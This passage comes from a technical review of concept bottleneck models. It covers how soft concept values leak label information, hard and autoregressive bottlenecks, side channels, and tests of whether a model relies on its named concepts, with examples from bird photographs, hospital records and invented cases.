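| z missing, one extra unit | above 0.999 | 0.68 and 0.69 |

The extra unit removed most of the leakage that the incomplete concept set had added to the labelled units, but those units leaked some information even with a complete set. The joint loss doesn't prevent two units from carrying the same information, so the extra unit can encode z without keeping it out of the others. And because the label depends on all three concepts, training the x unit to help predict the label also gives it some information about y and z. Mahinpei and colleagues add that this distorted f's apparent reliance on the concepts, making x look more important than it is in the rule that generated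 the labels.

The extra unit predicted z with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, so they conclude that it doesn't consistently align with the missing concept. However, an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because the unit then represents z with the sign reversed, and nothing in the training fixes the sign of an unlabelled unit. The wide spread suggests that the unit did encode z in many runs, with a positive sign in some and a negative sign in others. A user still couldn't tell which kind of run they had, or whether the unit also held information about x and y, as it did in some trials.

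### Decorrelated concepts

Another proposed remedy was concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin had introduced in 2020. It removes the correlations between the dimensions of a network layer, then rotates the result so that examples of each named concept score highest along that concept's dimension. Mahinpei and colleagues tried it on the digits 1 to 6, with the label "less than 4" and the concepts "is a 1", "is a 2" and "is a 3". They aligned dimensions with only the first two concepts.

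In most runs they could get a high AUC for only one of the two aligned concepts, so they examined a run in which both exceeded 0.9 and which passed the original method's purity checks. They then trained a small network to predict each of the three concepts from one dimension at a time. Its accuracy was over 95 per cent from any dimension, aligned or not. Always answering "no" would score about 83 per cent, since each digit makes up about a sixth of the images, but the dimensions were still far from pure.

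They give two reasons. First, correlation measures only linear dependence. If one unit takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and another is its square, their correlation is zero even though the first determines the second. Second, each "dimension" in this network is a grid of activations across the image. The standard purity checks reduce the grid to a single number before testing it, while the small network had access to the whole grid.

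This second reason is weaker in their own experiment, because the final classifier received only an average over each grid and so could not have used everything the small network found. The classifier's weights were still misleading. It gave a weight of 0.874 to the dimension for "is a 1" and 0.056 to the one for "is a 2", although the two concepts matter equally to the label.

Mahinpei and colleagues instead recommended minimising the mutual information between units, at least when the concepts are independent, but warned that one unit could still encode several missing concepts. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalise I(X;C), the information that the concept layer carries about the input, while trying to preserve its information about the label. This penalty should remove detail irrelevant to the label, but a leak that helps predict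 the label is harder to remove because the method tries to keep such information.

Mahinpei and colleagues also see a use for leakage. If soft values predict the label much better than hard ones, the concept set probably needs improving, and an expert may see what it lacks. They imagine a shop where people buy small apples and acidic grapefruit. About half of each kind sells, so "is an apple" and "is a grapefruit" predict nothing, but the narrower concepts "small apple" and "acidic grapefruit" predict sales perfectly.

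### Whether separate models hide the same information

Leakage would be easier to filter out if it took a different form in every model, because one could train several models and keep only what they agree on. *Distilled Representations Research Agenda*, an online research plan, similarly proposed training several autoencoders (networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it) and distilling them into one that encodes only the information they all encode in the same way.

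*Universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck*, a follow-up post from around 2023 on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, tested the idea on concept bottlenecks. It used the bird photographs with each photograph's own noisy concept labels instead of the species-wide majority vote, which makes the task harder and the leak more visible. Joint models identified about 70 per cent of the test birds and sequential models about 40 per cent. When the true concepts replaced all the predicted ones, sequential models did better, with about 30 per cent against about 15 per cent for joint models.

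The author trained two joint models separately and then fed the concept values from one model's g into the other model's f. Accuracy hardly changed, though it should have fallen to roughly the sequential level or below if each model had encoded the extra information in its own way. The two models had started from the same pretrained image network, with only the layers above it initialised afresh, and they had learned to encode the extra information in their concept values in much the same way. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to one of the models weakened the match but didn't eliminate it. Training the models with very different concept weights weakened it far more.

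The geometric explanation makes this less surprising. Two concept predictors that start from the same pretrained network inherit a similar arrangement of the photographs, so distances from their concept boundaries will tend to preserve similar information. The post doesn't test this directly, but two networks trained from scratch did not share their hidden information. That comparison is weak, as the author admits, because those networks were much less accurate at the task.

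In another result, the f of a sequential model did better with the concept values of joint models than with those of its own g, although it had never trained on them. Some of the joint models' advantage must therefore come from *when* they switch concepts on, which f can use without having been trained on their code. Joint models also differed most from sequential ones on concepts that are almost always absent or almost always present, which otherwise carry little information, though the strength of this pattern varied widely between models.

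The shared code also varied between models. A small classifier could identify which of two models had produced a given set of concept values 82 per cent of the time without dropout and 98 per cent with it, even when both models had the same settings. An f trained on a mixture of models can therefore distinguish their outputs and treat them differently, and training on such mixtures did not reduce the leak. The post presents these results as unfinished work on one dataset and essentially one architecture. Its author takes them as a hint that language models fine-tuned from a common base might hide information in similar ways, but did not test any.

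## 2022: the case for hard bottlenecks

The large leaks that researchers had found by the end of 2021 all occurred because the label predictor f had learned from the real numbers that the concept predictor g produced. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues argued that f should instead learn from true concepts and receive only zeros and ones.

### The argument

A probability of 0.95 can indicate that an animal has fur and also encode other information in its second decimal, but a binary value has no decimals to use this way. If every binary value in the list is correct, the list is identical to the list of true concepts, so it can't contain any additional information.

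Some binary values will be wrong, though, and the errors could form a pattern that reveals the label. Because f learns only from true concepts, it never learns what g's errors tend to mean. And g learns only from concept labels, so errors in predicting the label never push it towards producing a useful pattern.

If both halves hold, f uses only the stated concepts and combines them by a rule it learned from true examples. A user can then understand the explanation without knowing anything about g. In a leaky soft model, as Havasi and colleagues note, the user would need detailed knowledge of g to understand why a small change in the probability of "fur" changes the prediction from dog to cat.

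Interventions should also work better in a hard model. A correction deletes no extra information, the corrected value is the kind of input f was trained on, and the value to insert is obvious. Almudévar and colleagues point out that in a soft model, the true value of a concept doesn't determine the number f should receive, because that number may depend on other features of the image. They describe the hard bottleneck as an ad hoc way of imposing the limit on information that ordinary CBMs lack.

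The argument mainly concerns the dependence condition. Nothing in it requires g to recognise fur by looking at fur.

### Why hard models lose accuracy

Hard models were considered less accurate than soft ones. Havasi and colleagues traced the difference to two kinds of information that only soft models can recover, through leakage.

One kind is the information that an incomplete concept set leaves out. To address this, they proposed a side channel of unnamed concepts and a score for how complete the named set is.

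The other kind is information about which concepts go together. An ordinary g predicts each concept separately, given the image. Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal that has either fur or scales, and g reasonably gives "fur" a probability of 0.6 and "scales" a probability of 0.4. When the hard model samples the two concepts independently, it gets both fur and scales 24 per cent of the time, and neither another 24 per cent of the time. The hard model's f was not trained on either combination, so its outputs for them are arbitrary, and they make up nearly half of the average.

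A soft model that trains f on g's predictions doesn't have this problem, because f can learn that 0.6 and 0.4 together mean "one or the other, probably fur". Some of the accuracy a soft model gains from its decimals therefore comes from interpreting g's uncertainty sensibly, not from a hidden code.

### Predicting concepts one after another

The remedy that Havasi and colleagues proposed is an autoregressive concept predictor, which predicts the concepts in a fixed order and uses the earlier ones to predict the later ones. The probability of a whole list of K concepts is then

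p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(c_K | x, c₁, …, c_{K−1}).

Each factor has its own small network, which receives features of the image and the values of all earlier concepts. During training, those concept values are the true ones. At test time, the model samples the concepts in order and feeds each sampled value into the networks for all later concepts.

In the example, suppose the model predicts "fur" first, again with probability 0.6. The network for "scales" then gives a probability of 0.01 if the sample has fur and 0.99 if it doesn't. The overall probability of scales is still about 0.4, but the impossible animals almost disappear:

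| Sampled animal | Concepts predicted separately | Concepts predicted in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Fur and scales | 0.24 | 0.006 |
| Fur only | 0.36 | 0.594 |
| Scales only | 0.16 | 0.396 |
| Neither | 0.24 | 0.004 |

Interventions become more complicated. If the expert corrects "fur", the model inserts the true value and the networks later in the list use it as input. If she corrects "scales", the model has already sampled "fur" without using that correction, so 60 per cent of its samples will be furry animals with scales.

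Havasi and colleagues solve this with importance weighting. The model samples the uncorrected concepts in order, inserts the expert's values where she has supplied them, and gives each sample a weight equal to the probability that the model itself would have assigned to those values:

w = product, over the corrected concepts k, of p(ĉ_k | x, c₁, …, c_{k−1}),

where ĉ_k is the value the expert supplied. The final answer is the weighted average of f's outputs, Σ w f(c) / Σ w. In the example, furry samples get a weight of 0.01 and the others get 0.99. The weighted share of furry animals is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.396), or about 1.5 per cent. By confirming the scales, the expert has also corrected the fur, even though fur comes earlier in the list.

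The model in the paper draws 200 samples. In this example, about 80 of them would carry nearly all the weight, which is enough. If an expert's correction contradicted 99 per cent of the samples, only about two would count, and the answer could vary a lot between runs.

When a designer already knows which concepts exclude one another, a softmax is a simpler solution. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* applies one to each such group, making the group's probabilities sum to 1, instead of using a separate sigmoid for each concept. Leakage was also lower with the softmax in the paper's experiments. The autoregressive model, however, can also learn looser associations that nobody has written down, such as the tendency of yellow crowns and yellow bellies to occur together.

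### Hospital records and birds

Havasi and colleagues tested the models on the bird photographs (CUB) and on MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. The hospital task is to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, which rises as a patient's vital signs move away from normal. For example, very low blood pressure adds 3 points and a mild fever adds 1. The 22 concepts are conditions like these. The database has no concept labels, so the researchers constructed them. The data cover 17,289 patients at 796,250 points in time, and no patient appears in both the training and the test set.

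Both concept sets are complete, so differences between the models can't come from missing concepts. They can only come from how g predicts the concepts, how the models are trained, or what kind of value f receives.

| Model | Hospital concepts | Hospital score | Bird concepts | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
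| Soft joint, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

Concept accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model gets every concept right, which for a bird means all 112. Most of the individual concepts predicted by the joint model with λ = 0.01 may well have been right, even though its concept accuracy was only 0.1 per cent. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with the same λ, about 3 per cent of its individual concept predictions were wrong, an average of three or four per photograph. If the errors are spread over nearly all the photographs, the model will get every concept right in almost none of them. The independent model had a slightly higher error rate in the original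 experiments, but here it got every concept right for 48.1 per cent of photographs. This suggests that its errors are concentrated in the other half, probably in birds whose species the model has misjudged.

Label accuracy can exceed concept accuracy without leakage, because one wrong attribute out of 112 needn't change the species, and two different sets of abnormal vital signs can add up to the same warning score. Havasi and colleagues argue that soft models could combine low concept accuracy with high label accuracy only by leaking, but the hard model's label accuracy on birds is also 11.5 percentage points above its concept accuracy.

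Comparing the soft bird models with each other gives better evidence. The joint model with λ = 0.1 and the independent model have almost the same concept accuracy, 47.9 and 48.1 per cent, and both have a linear f. Yet the joint model's species accuracy is 82.7 per cent, while the independent model's is 72.8. Sequential training, in which f can adapt to g but g can't adapt to the label, accounts for only about one of these ten points. Most of the gain appears only when errors in predicting the label also influence g, as one would expect from leakage.

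On the hospital task, by contrast, a lower concept weight did not improve label accuracy. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.01 lowered concept accuracy by 6.6 points and label accuracy by 0.1 points.

The hard autoregressive model did best on three of the four measures, and on bird species it came within a percentage point of the best joint model. Its two bird figures, 81.4 and 81.7 per cent, are nearly identical, probably because all birds of a species share their concept values in CUB. Once the model has sampled enough attributes to identify a species, it can fill in the rest with little information from the image. It would then get either the species and all the attributes right, or many of the attributes wrong. If so, high concept accuracy on this dataset partly measures how well g recognises species, and g could still be inferring the concept "black legs" from the rest of the bird.

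### What happened when experts corrected the concepts

Havasi and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing groups of related concepts with their true values, up to five groups for patients and more than twenty for birds. The label accuracy of the sequential and joint models fell quickly, and these models still mislabeled some examples after every concept had its true value. The hard model and the soft independent model improved with more corrections, and the hard autoregressive model had the highest accuracy on both datasets.

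The sequential model's decline is a little surprising, because interventions improved the sequential bird model in the original experiments. The form of the intervention may explain the difference. Koh and colleagues replaced logits with values near the ends of the range f was trained on, whereas Havasi and colleagues passed probabilities to f and set them to exactly 0 or 1.

Galliamov and colleagues later found a similar contrast on CUB. The accuracy of their soft joint models dipped partway through a series of corrections, while the hard models reached high accuracy once most concept groups had been corrected. But the hard models started well below the models with an information penalty and improved slowly over the first few corrections, especially on a dataset with broader animal categories. A busy radiologist may correct only two or three concepts, so a model that needs many corrections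 to catch up would be of limited use to her.

### Binary values or independent training?

The soft independent model is trained the same way as the hard model, so it helps separate the effects of binary values and independent training. According to Havasi and colleagues, leakage occurs only with sequential and joint training, so this model shouldn't leak either.

The soft independent model predicted every concept correctly for 48.1 per cent of the bird photographs, against 68.0 per cent for the hard model. Leakage can't explain this gap, because label errors never influenced the concept predictor g in either model. Nor can binary values, because g minimises the same concept loss on the same photographs in both models, and its outputs are made binary only afterwards. Something else in the training of g must have differed, and the obvious candidate is its length. The soft bird models trained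 for 60 epochs (passes through the data), the hard model for 150 and the autoregressive model for 200. On the hospital records, all these models trained for 20 epochs, and the soft independent and hard models had the same concept accuracy, 38.7 per cent.

The soft bird models also used a linear label predictor f, following the original experiments, while f in the hard models had a hidden layer of 200 units. The hard model reached 79.5 per cent species accuracy, against 72.8 per cent for the soft independent model, but some of that lead may come from its larger f and longer training. The joint models might also have done better than 82.7 per cent with a larger f and longer training.

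The hospital data allow a cleaner comparison. With the same g and the same type of f, the hard model predicted 46.6 per cent of scores correctly and the soft independent model 45.9 per cent. The hard model probably did slightly better because f had trained only on zeros and ones, which the hard model also gives it at test time, while the soft model gives it decimals. The autoregressive model reached 48.5 per cent, also without additional epochs, though each epoch took more than six times as long.

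The intervention curves support the same conclusion. The soft independent model passes decimals to f and still improves when an expert corrects its concepts. The models that got worse were those whose f had learned from predicted concepts. Training f on true concepts therefore seems to explain much of the benefit for interventions that the paper attributes to hard values.

Sampling binary values doesn't by itself remove a code, either. In the invented cat-and-dog classifier, g outputs 0.95 for "fur" and 0.90 for "tail" when the image shows a cat, and the reverse for a dog. A threshold would remove this code, but sampling produces "fur without a tail" 9.5 per cent of the time for cats and 4.5 per cent of the time for dogs, and the opposite for "tail without fur". Suppose f gives "cat" a probability of 1 for fur without a tail, 0 for a tail without fur, and 0.5 otherwise. The average probability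 of "cat" is then 0.525 for cats and 0.475 for dogs. With enough samples, a model that picks the likelier animal would be right every time.

The averaging is safe in the hard model of Havasi and colleagues because they train g and f independently, so g isn't trained to produce this code and f isn't trained to decode it. All the real animals in the example have both fur and a tail, so nothing in the training data teaches f to favor "cat" for a furry animal without a tail.

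Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, supplied some evidence on the missing combination, hard values with an f that learns from predictions. They trained an ordinary hard model jointly, using a technique that samples a 0 or 1 for f but lets label errors flow back to g as if the step were smooth. They compared it with an independently trained autoregressive model built on the same image network. Here concept accuracy is the average over individual concepts:

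| Dataset and model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, hard joint | 95.0% | 67.7% |
| CUB, hard autoregressive | 95.3% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, hard joint | 85.5% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10, hard autoregressive | 85.3% | 68.9% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten everyday categories, with 143 concept labels supplied by a vision-language model. The autoregressive model was slightly better on birds and slightly worse on CIFAR-10, so the large gain in the 2022 bird results doesn't hold in general. The autoregressive model also took about 15 times as long to make predictions, because it has to sample the concepts one at a time.

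As an alternative, Vandenhirtz and colleagues draw the logits from a multivariate normal distribution, with covariances learned by g. If an expert changes the logit of concept 1 from its mean μ₁ to η₁, the mean for concept 2 shifts by (Σ₁₂/Σ₁₁)(η₁ − μ₁), where Σ₁₁ is the variance of the first logit and Σ₁₂ is its covariance with the second. With a variance of 4 and a covariance of −3.2, raising the logit for "fur" by 3 from its mean lowers the mean for "scales" by 2.4. The model can update all the other concepts at once this way and then sample binary values for f. This model had better label accuracy than the autoregressive model after a few corrections, but the autoregressive model matched or overtook it once nearly all the concepts had their true values. Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute that late advantage to independent training.

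Independent training didn't always help. On CIFAR-100, with 100 categories and 892 machine-labelled concepts, the autoregressive model's accuracy dipped during the interventions. The researchers thought this was probably because f, having learned only from the concept labels, was poorly matched to g's noisy predictions. An independently trained model with binary inputs should be among the least likely to leak, so a falling intervention curve is not sufficient evidence that a model leaks.

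### Keeping the uncertainty without the distance

A hard value discards g's uncertainty, which can be useful, along with any leaked information. Lockhart and colleagues tried to remove the leakage but preserve the uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps switching off random units at test time, so repeated runs on the same input give slightly different outputs.

Their method thresholds g's output on every run and then averages the resulting zeros and ones. If an input lies far from the concept's decision boundary, every run gives the same result and the average is exactly 0 or 1, however far away the input is. Near the boundary the results vary, and the average might be 0.6. So f receives a number that indicates how uncertain g's prediction is, but for most inputs that number carries no information about their distance from the boundary.

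They tested this on two-dimensional clusters they call BLOBS, on several variants of these, and on the parity of handwritten digits. In "overlapping clusters", all the points with label 0 lie in one region where the concept can't be determined, so being unsure about the concept is a sign of label 0. In "ambiguous clusters", two of the clusters lie close to the boundary.

| Label accuracy | Hard | Hard with dropout | Soft | Soft with dropout |
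|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clusters | 49.5% | 49.7% | 85.6% | 83.7% |
| Clusters without the concept | 47.4% | 48.7% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| Ambiguous clusters | 48.6% | 59.5% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Overlapping clusters | 51.9% | 95.2% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Digits without 3s and 4s | 50.5% | 50.2% | 67.3% | 64.9% |
| All digits | 59.6% | 59.8% | 64.2% | 62.7% |

With thresholded dropout, accuracy stayed at chance on the original clusters and on the digits without 3s and 4s, where higher accuracy would have meant leakage. With overlapping clusters, accuracy rose from 51.9 to 95.2 per cent, though individual runs ranged from 69.8 to 100. Averaging the soft outputs over many runs did not work, because each output still depended on the distance, and so did the average.

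The gain on the ambiguous clusters was modest. Lockhart and colleagues intended uncertainty to indicate label 1 there, but according to the cluster centres they list, the two clusters near the boundary have different labels, so uncertainty would be a poor clue to the label.

Whether the 95.2 per cent is free of leakage depends on the definition of leakage. In the overlapping clusters, the true concept gives essentially no information about the label, while the averaged prediction gives a great deal, which is leakage under the mutual-information definition. Lockhart and colleagues count it as legitimate because the averaged prediction represents uncertainty about the concept. A user who sees "concept: 0.5, therefore label 0" can see what f used, but can't tell from the concept's name that the value reflects how hard the concept was to judge.

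The dropout method also averages at a different step from a hard CBM. Havasi and colleagues average the outputs of f, so f never receives a fraction. Lockhart and colleagues average the concepts first and train f on the resulting fractions, so f can learn to use any information in how often the samples disagree. They tested the method only on small artificial datasets and digits, with a nearest-neighbour f.

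### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) left the concepts as real numbers. They regard leakage as a problem of domain shift, in which a model receives inputs unlike its training data. A g trained only on 4s and 5s to recognize "is a 4" and "is a 5" still outputs numbers when given an 8, and those numbers reflect the shape of the 8. More training on 4s and 5s won't stop this. In their view, it can make the leakage worse, because the better the concept values capture the known digits, the more they may reveal about related unknown ones.

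Their model has an encoder that turns an image into named concepts and some additional unnamed factors. A decoder reconstructs the image from all of them, while f receives only the named concepts. The model also learns a typical point, or prototype, for each class in the space of these values. It rejects an input as unfamiliar if the reconstruction is poor or the input is too far from every prototype. The researchers set the limits to accept 95 per cent of the training examples, so the model will also reject some ordinary images.

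Marconato and colleagues tested the new model on a variant of the parity experiment. Mahinpei and colleagues had removed the 4s and 5s from the training images. Marconato and colleagues instead trained the concepts only on 4s and 5s, then tested whether a linear classifier f could use them to tell odd from even among the other eight digits. They measured leakage as 2 × |accuracy − 0.5|, which is 0 per cent for guessing and 100 per cent for perfect classification. An ordinary CBM leaked about 28 per cent (64 per cent accuracy), and the new model leaked about 2 per cent.

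Nearly all of this improvement came from the rejections. The model rejected about 85 per cent of the test images, and the researchers gave each of these a random label. Without the rejection step, the encoder and decoder gave no protection, and the researchers measured a leakage rate of 30 per cent. At that rate, the remaining 15 per cent of images would have produced total leakage of 4.5 per cent, which is close to the result.

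A second test used dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes. In training, shape, size and rotation varied but position hardly changed. The label at test time depended on position, which was not among the model's concepts. An ordinary CBM leaked 80 per cent, and the new model leaked 98 per cent without its rejection step. The full model rejected almost all the test images and leaked a negligible amount.

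Refusing to answer makes sense when a model that has learned only 4s and 5s is shown an 8. It doesn't help with the kind of leakage that joint training encourages, which also occurs on familiar images. When Mahinpei and colleagues left out one of three concepts, the training and test data came from the same source, so a filter for unfamiliar inputs would have had no basis for rejecting the test examples.

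Marconato and colleagues also addressed what the concept values mean. They call a set of learned concepts aligned if each one depends on a single real factor, such as size, and rises or falls steadily with it. A concept value that mixed size with position would fail this test even if it predicted size well. In experiments on three image datasets, with between 1 and 100 per cent of the training examples labelled, their model was better aligned than an ordinary CBM in 13 of 15 comparisons and had similar label accuracy in 14. A later paper on the same framework, *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), notes that the model needs a moderate number of concept labels. Its concepts also have to match the vocabulary of the people who read the explanations, and they may not do so even if they match the factors that generated the data.

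## 2022 to 2026: side channels and how a model can ignore its concepts

A hard model with an incomplete concept set lacks information that it needs to predict the label. New labels are expensive, and experts may not know which concept is missing. Many designers have therefore added a side channel, so that

label = f(c, z(x)),

where c is the list of predicted concepts and z(x) is a list of unnamed values that a network computes from the image x. The extra unit that Mahinpei and colleagues tried in 2021 was a small side channel of this kind.

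A model with a side channel can often match an ordinary network's accuracy, no matter how poor its concept set is. But it can also ignore the concepts entirely, as the linear model that Debot and Marra describe does.

### Two models with the same accuracy

In the invented collection of knees used earlier, a bone spur is a clue to severe arthritis but does not settle the grade. Write 1 for a spur and 1 for a severe grade. A side channel can supply the missing information in at least two ways:

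| Knee | Share of knees | Spur (c) | Grade | z in a model that answers z | z in a model that answers c + z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, spur | 40% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Severe, no spur | 10% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mild, spur | 10% | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Mild, no spur | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both models predict the spur correctly, display it to the user and grade every knee correctly. They have the same concept loss and the same label loss, so the usual training objective does not favor either one. But if a radiologist marks the spur as absent in a severe knee that has one, the second model changes its grade to mild, while the first model's grade stays the same.

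Training could easily produce the first model, because its z only has to encode the grade, while the second model's z has to encode the difference between the grade and the spur. The first model's grade also stays correct when the concept predictor g misses a spur.

A model can predict both concepts and labels accurately without using the concepts to predict the labels. Koh and colleagues trained a network to predict the two side by side, with neither prediction feeding into the other. It misidentified 16.2 per cent of the bird photographs, compared with 17.5 per cent for their standard model, probably because learning the concepts gave the network better features.

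Most models with a side channel will fall between the two in the table, which makes interventions hard to interpret. As Koh and colleagues warned, the side channel may still convey a concept after a user has changed the concept's displayed value. Suppose f adds 3 points to its severity score for the displayed spur and another 3 for a unit in z that also tracks spurs. Deleting the displayed spur lowers the score by 3, but removing all the evidence of a spur would lower it by 6. The user would conclude that spurs affect the score half as much as they do.

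### Unnamed binary concepts

Havasi and colleagues added a side channel to their hard autoregressive model in 2022. It consists of binary units without names, 20 for the hospital records (MIMIC-III) and 100 for the birds (CUB). Larger numbers did not noticeably improve accuracy. Training maximises

log p(c | x) + log E[p(y | c, z)],

where E averages over samples of z that the model draws for the image. The first term trains the named concepts. The second favours any z that makes the correct label more probable, and neither term restricts what z can represent. Because the units are sampled zeros and ones, ordinary gradients can't pass through them. The researchers used the REINFORCE estimator instead, which makes a sample of z more probable in proportion to how well it helped predict the label.

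Making the side-channel units binary does little to limit how much information they can carry. Four bits can distinguish the 16 possible warning scores in the hospital task, and eight can distinguish 200 bird species, so both side channels have several times the bits needed to encode the label.

A user of this model can choose whether to use the side channel at prediction time. Without it, the model needs the distribution of z for the given concepts, p(z | c), and computing this from the data would require a pass through the whole dataset for every prediction. Havasi and colleagues therefore trained a small network with one hidden layer to estimate it. The model samples z from this estimate instead of from the image and averages the resulting answers. They recommend leaving out the side channel when a person must know every concept behind the prediction, and using it when accuracy matters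 more and a partial explanation is enough.

To test the design, they trained models on only some of the available concept groups, such as the concepts for blood pressure without those for temperature. The hard model with the side channel was as accurate as a soft joint model trained on the same concepts. When they averaged out the side channel, its accuracy matched that of a hard model built without one. They concluded that the side channel holds exactly the information missing from the concepts, which is also what the soft joint model leaks.

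The two matches don't quite establish this, because both models in the table above would pass the same test, even though in one of them z contains the entire grade and f ignores the spur. Among knees with a spur, 80 per cent are severe, so sampling z for "spur present" gives a severe answer 80 per cent of the time in either model. The averaged answer then follows the spur and is right for 80 per cent of knees, as in a hard model without a side channel.

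### Interventions with the side channel in place

Havasi and colleagues also tested Koh and colleagues' concern that a side channel would make interventions ineffective, and found that interventions still worked. On the hospital records, the intervention curves of the side-channel models matched that of a hard model trained on every concept. On birds, interventions helped less with only one or two concept groups, but the models soon caught up.

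Training f on the true concepts may explain this success. In the formula above, c stands for the true concepts, while z comes from the image. Even the best hospital model predicted only 48.5 per cent of scores from its inputs, so a z computed from those inputs could not have been a very good substitute for the true concepts, which determine the score. An f that ignored c would have had a high training loss. A photograph is much more informative about a bird's species, so z was a better substitute for c on CUB, which fits the weaker result there. If this is right, training f independently on the true concepts protects against a side channel in much the same way as it protects against leakage, but less so when z can predict the label about as well as c can.

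Effective interventions also don't rule out heavy use of the side channel z. Debot and Marra note that a model can respond strongly to its concepts and still get a lot of information about the label from z.

### Residuals, concept vectors and selected rules

Another design starts from a model that already works with concepts alone. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou introduced it in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), which obtains its concepts from the internal activations of a network after training. Their hybrid version freezes the concept-based part and trains a residual, a second predictor whose output it adds to the first:

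score = f(c) + r(x).

Since f is frozen, training the residual r can't weaken the concepts' influence on the score, and deleting r recovers the original model. Correcting a concept also moves the score by the same amount as it did without r. But r can outweigh the concepts. If the concepts add 2 points for "severe" and r subtracts 5, the model predicts "mild" even though every displayed concept favours "severe". Correcting one of these concepts might move the score by a point and leave the prediction unchanged.

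Debot and Marra tested a related design, modelled on *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang and colleagues, 2024), in which one term of the loss trains the concept-based part to predict the label accurately. This only slightly reduced the model's reliance on its side channel.

The side channel is harder to spot in concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues introduced in 2022. For each concept, a network computes two vectors from the image, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability p:

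v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻.

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts. Each vector has a concept's name attached, but it also has room for other information. For example, a network could compute these vectors for "bone spur":

| Knee | v⁺ (spur present) | v⁻ (spur absent) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | (1, 0.9) | (0, 0.9) |
| Mild | (1, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) |

The first number depends on whether there is a spur. The second encodes the grade and is the same for every value of p, so it does not change when p is rounded to 0 or 1, or corrected. Making the concept hard therefore does not reduce leakage through the side channel.

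To make these models respond to corrections, their designers simulate interventions during training by randomly replacing some predicted probabilities with true values. This trains f on corrected concepts and encourages it to use p, because the true values are more reliable than g's predictions. It does not penalise f for also using the second number.

Some side channels produce output that a person can read. Debot and Marra discuss models in which a network looks at the image and picks or writes a logical rule, which f then applies to the concepts. If an x-ray shows all five signs that a model checks for, the rule could be "severe if all five are present", "severe if the first is present" or simply "severe". All three give the same answer, but the last uses no concepts. The user can read the rule but can't tell from it why the network produced it for this patient.

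### The completeness score

Havasi and colleagues proposed a score to show when the named concepts are insufficient:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

The numerator is the information the concepts give about the label, and the denominator is the information the concepts and the input give about it together. In the invented collection, the spur supplies 0.28 bits about the grade and the x-ray supplies the full 1 bit, so C = 0.28. If the x-ray and the spur together supplied only 0.56 bits, perhaps because radiologists disagreed about the grades, C would be 0.5. At C = 1, the input adds no information about the label beyond what the concepts give.

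These quantities are hard to calculate for images, so Havasi and colleagues estimate them with the side-channel model. They compare how well the model predicts the label when it samples z from the concepts and when it samples z from the image. In their experiments, the estimate rose as they added concept groups and reached 1 once the concept set was complete.

On the bird dataset, C reached 1 even though adding more true concepts still improved species prediction. Havasi and colleagues explain that a useful concept may not be visible in the image. For example, belly colour may distinguish two species, but a side channel can't get this information from a photograph that hides the belly. C therefore measures whether the image contains useful information beyond the concepts, and a set with C = 1 may still lack useful concepts that an expert could provide.

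The score, C, is a property of the data, so it does not help show how much a model relies on its side channel, although Havasi and colleagues suggest that it does. Both models in the first table have a C of 0.28, but only one of them uses the spur.

A model that ignores its concepts can even get a perfect score. Suppose the concepts determine the label, z is a copy of the label, and f outputs whatever z contains. The concepts then also determine z, so the small network can predict z from c without error. The model is right every time whether it samples z from the concepts or from the image, which gives C = 1. In normal use, however, changing all the concepts while keeping z fixed would never change the answer. Debot and Marra make the same argument about a linear f that gives all its weight to a single side-channel unit.

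In this case, averaging out z would also make the model look responsive, because when a user changes the concepts, the small network infers a new z from them and the answer changes. But the small network is then the real label predictor, and the model doesn't use it for normal predictions.

### Testing what the answer depends on

To test whether a model relies on its concepts c or its side channel z, one of them has to be changed independently of the image to see which one the answer follows. One such test holds z fixed and changes every concept. Setting the concepts to their true values is a weak form of this test, because if z already identifies the right species, the answer stays right whichever input f uses. A stronger form gives the model a photograph of a gull with the concept values of a cardinal. If it still answers "gull", it got the species from z. But f was never trained on such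 contradictions, so its response may not reflect how it combines c and z in ordinary cases.

A second option is to remove z, usually by setting it to zero. If the answers barely change, the model didn't need z. If they change a lot, the model may rely on z, or f may never have been trained with z set to zero.

Debot and Marra replace z with one typical value for every input. Their sidechannel independence score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which this replacement leaves the model's answer unchanged. In the first table, z averages 0 for the model that answers c + z, so after the replacement that model answers "severe" whenever there is a spur. This matches its normal answer for 80 per cent of knees. For the model that answers z, the average is 0.5, and after the replacement it gives every knee the same answer, which matches its normal answer for 50 per cent of knees. SIS therefore distinguishes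 the two models, which C could not do.

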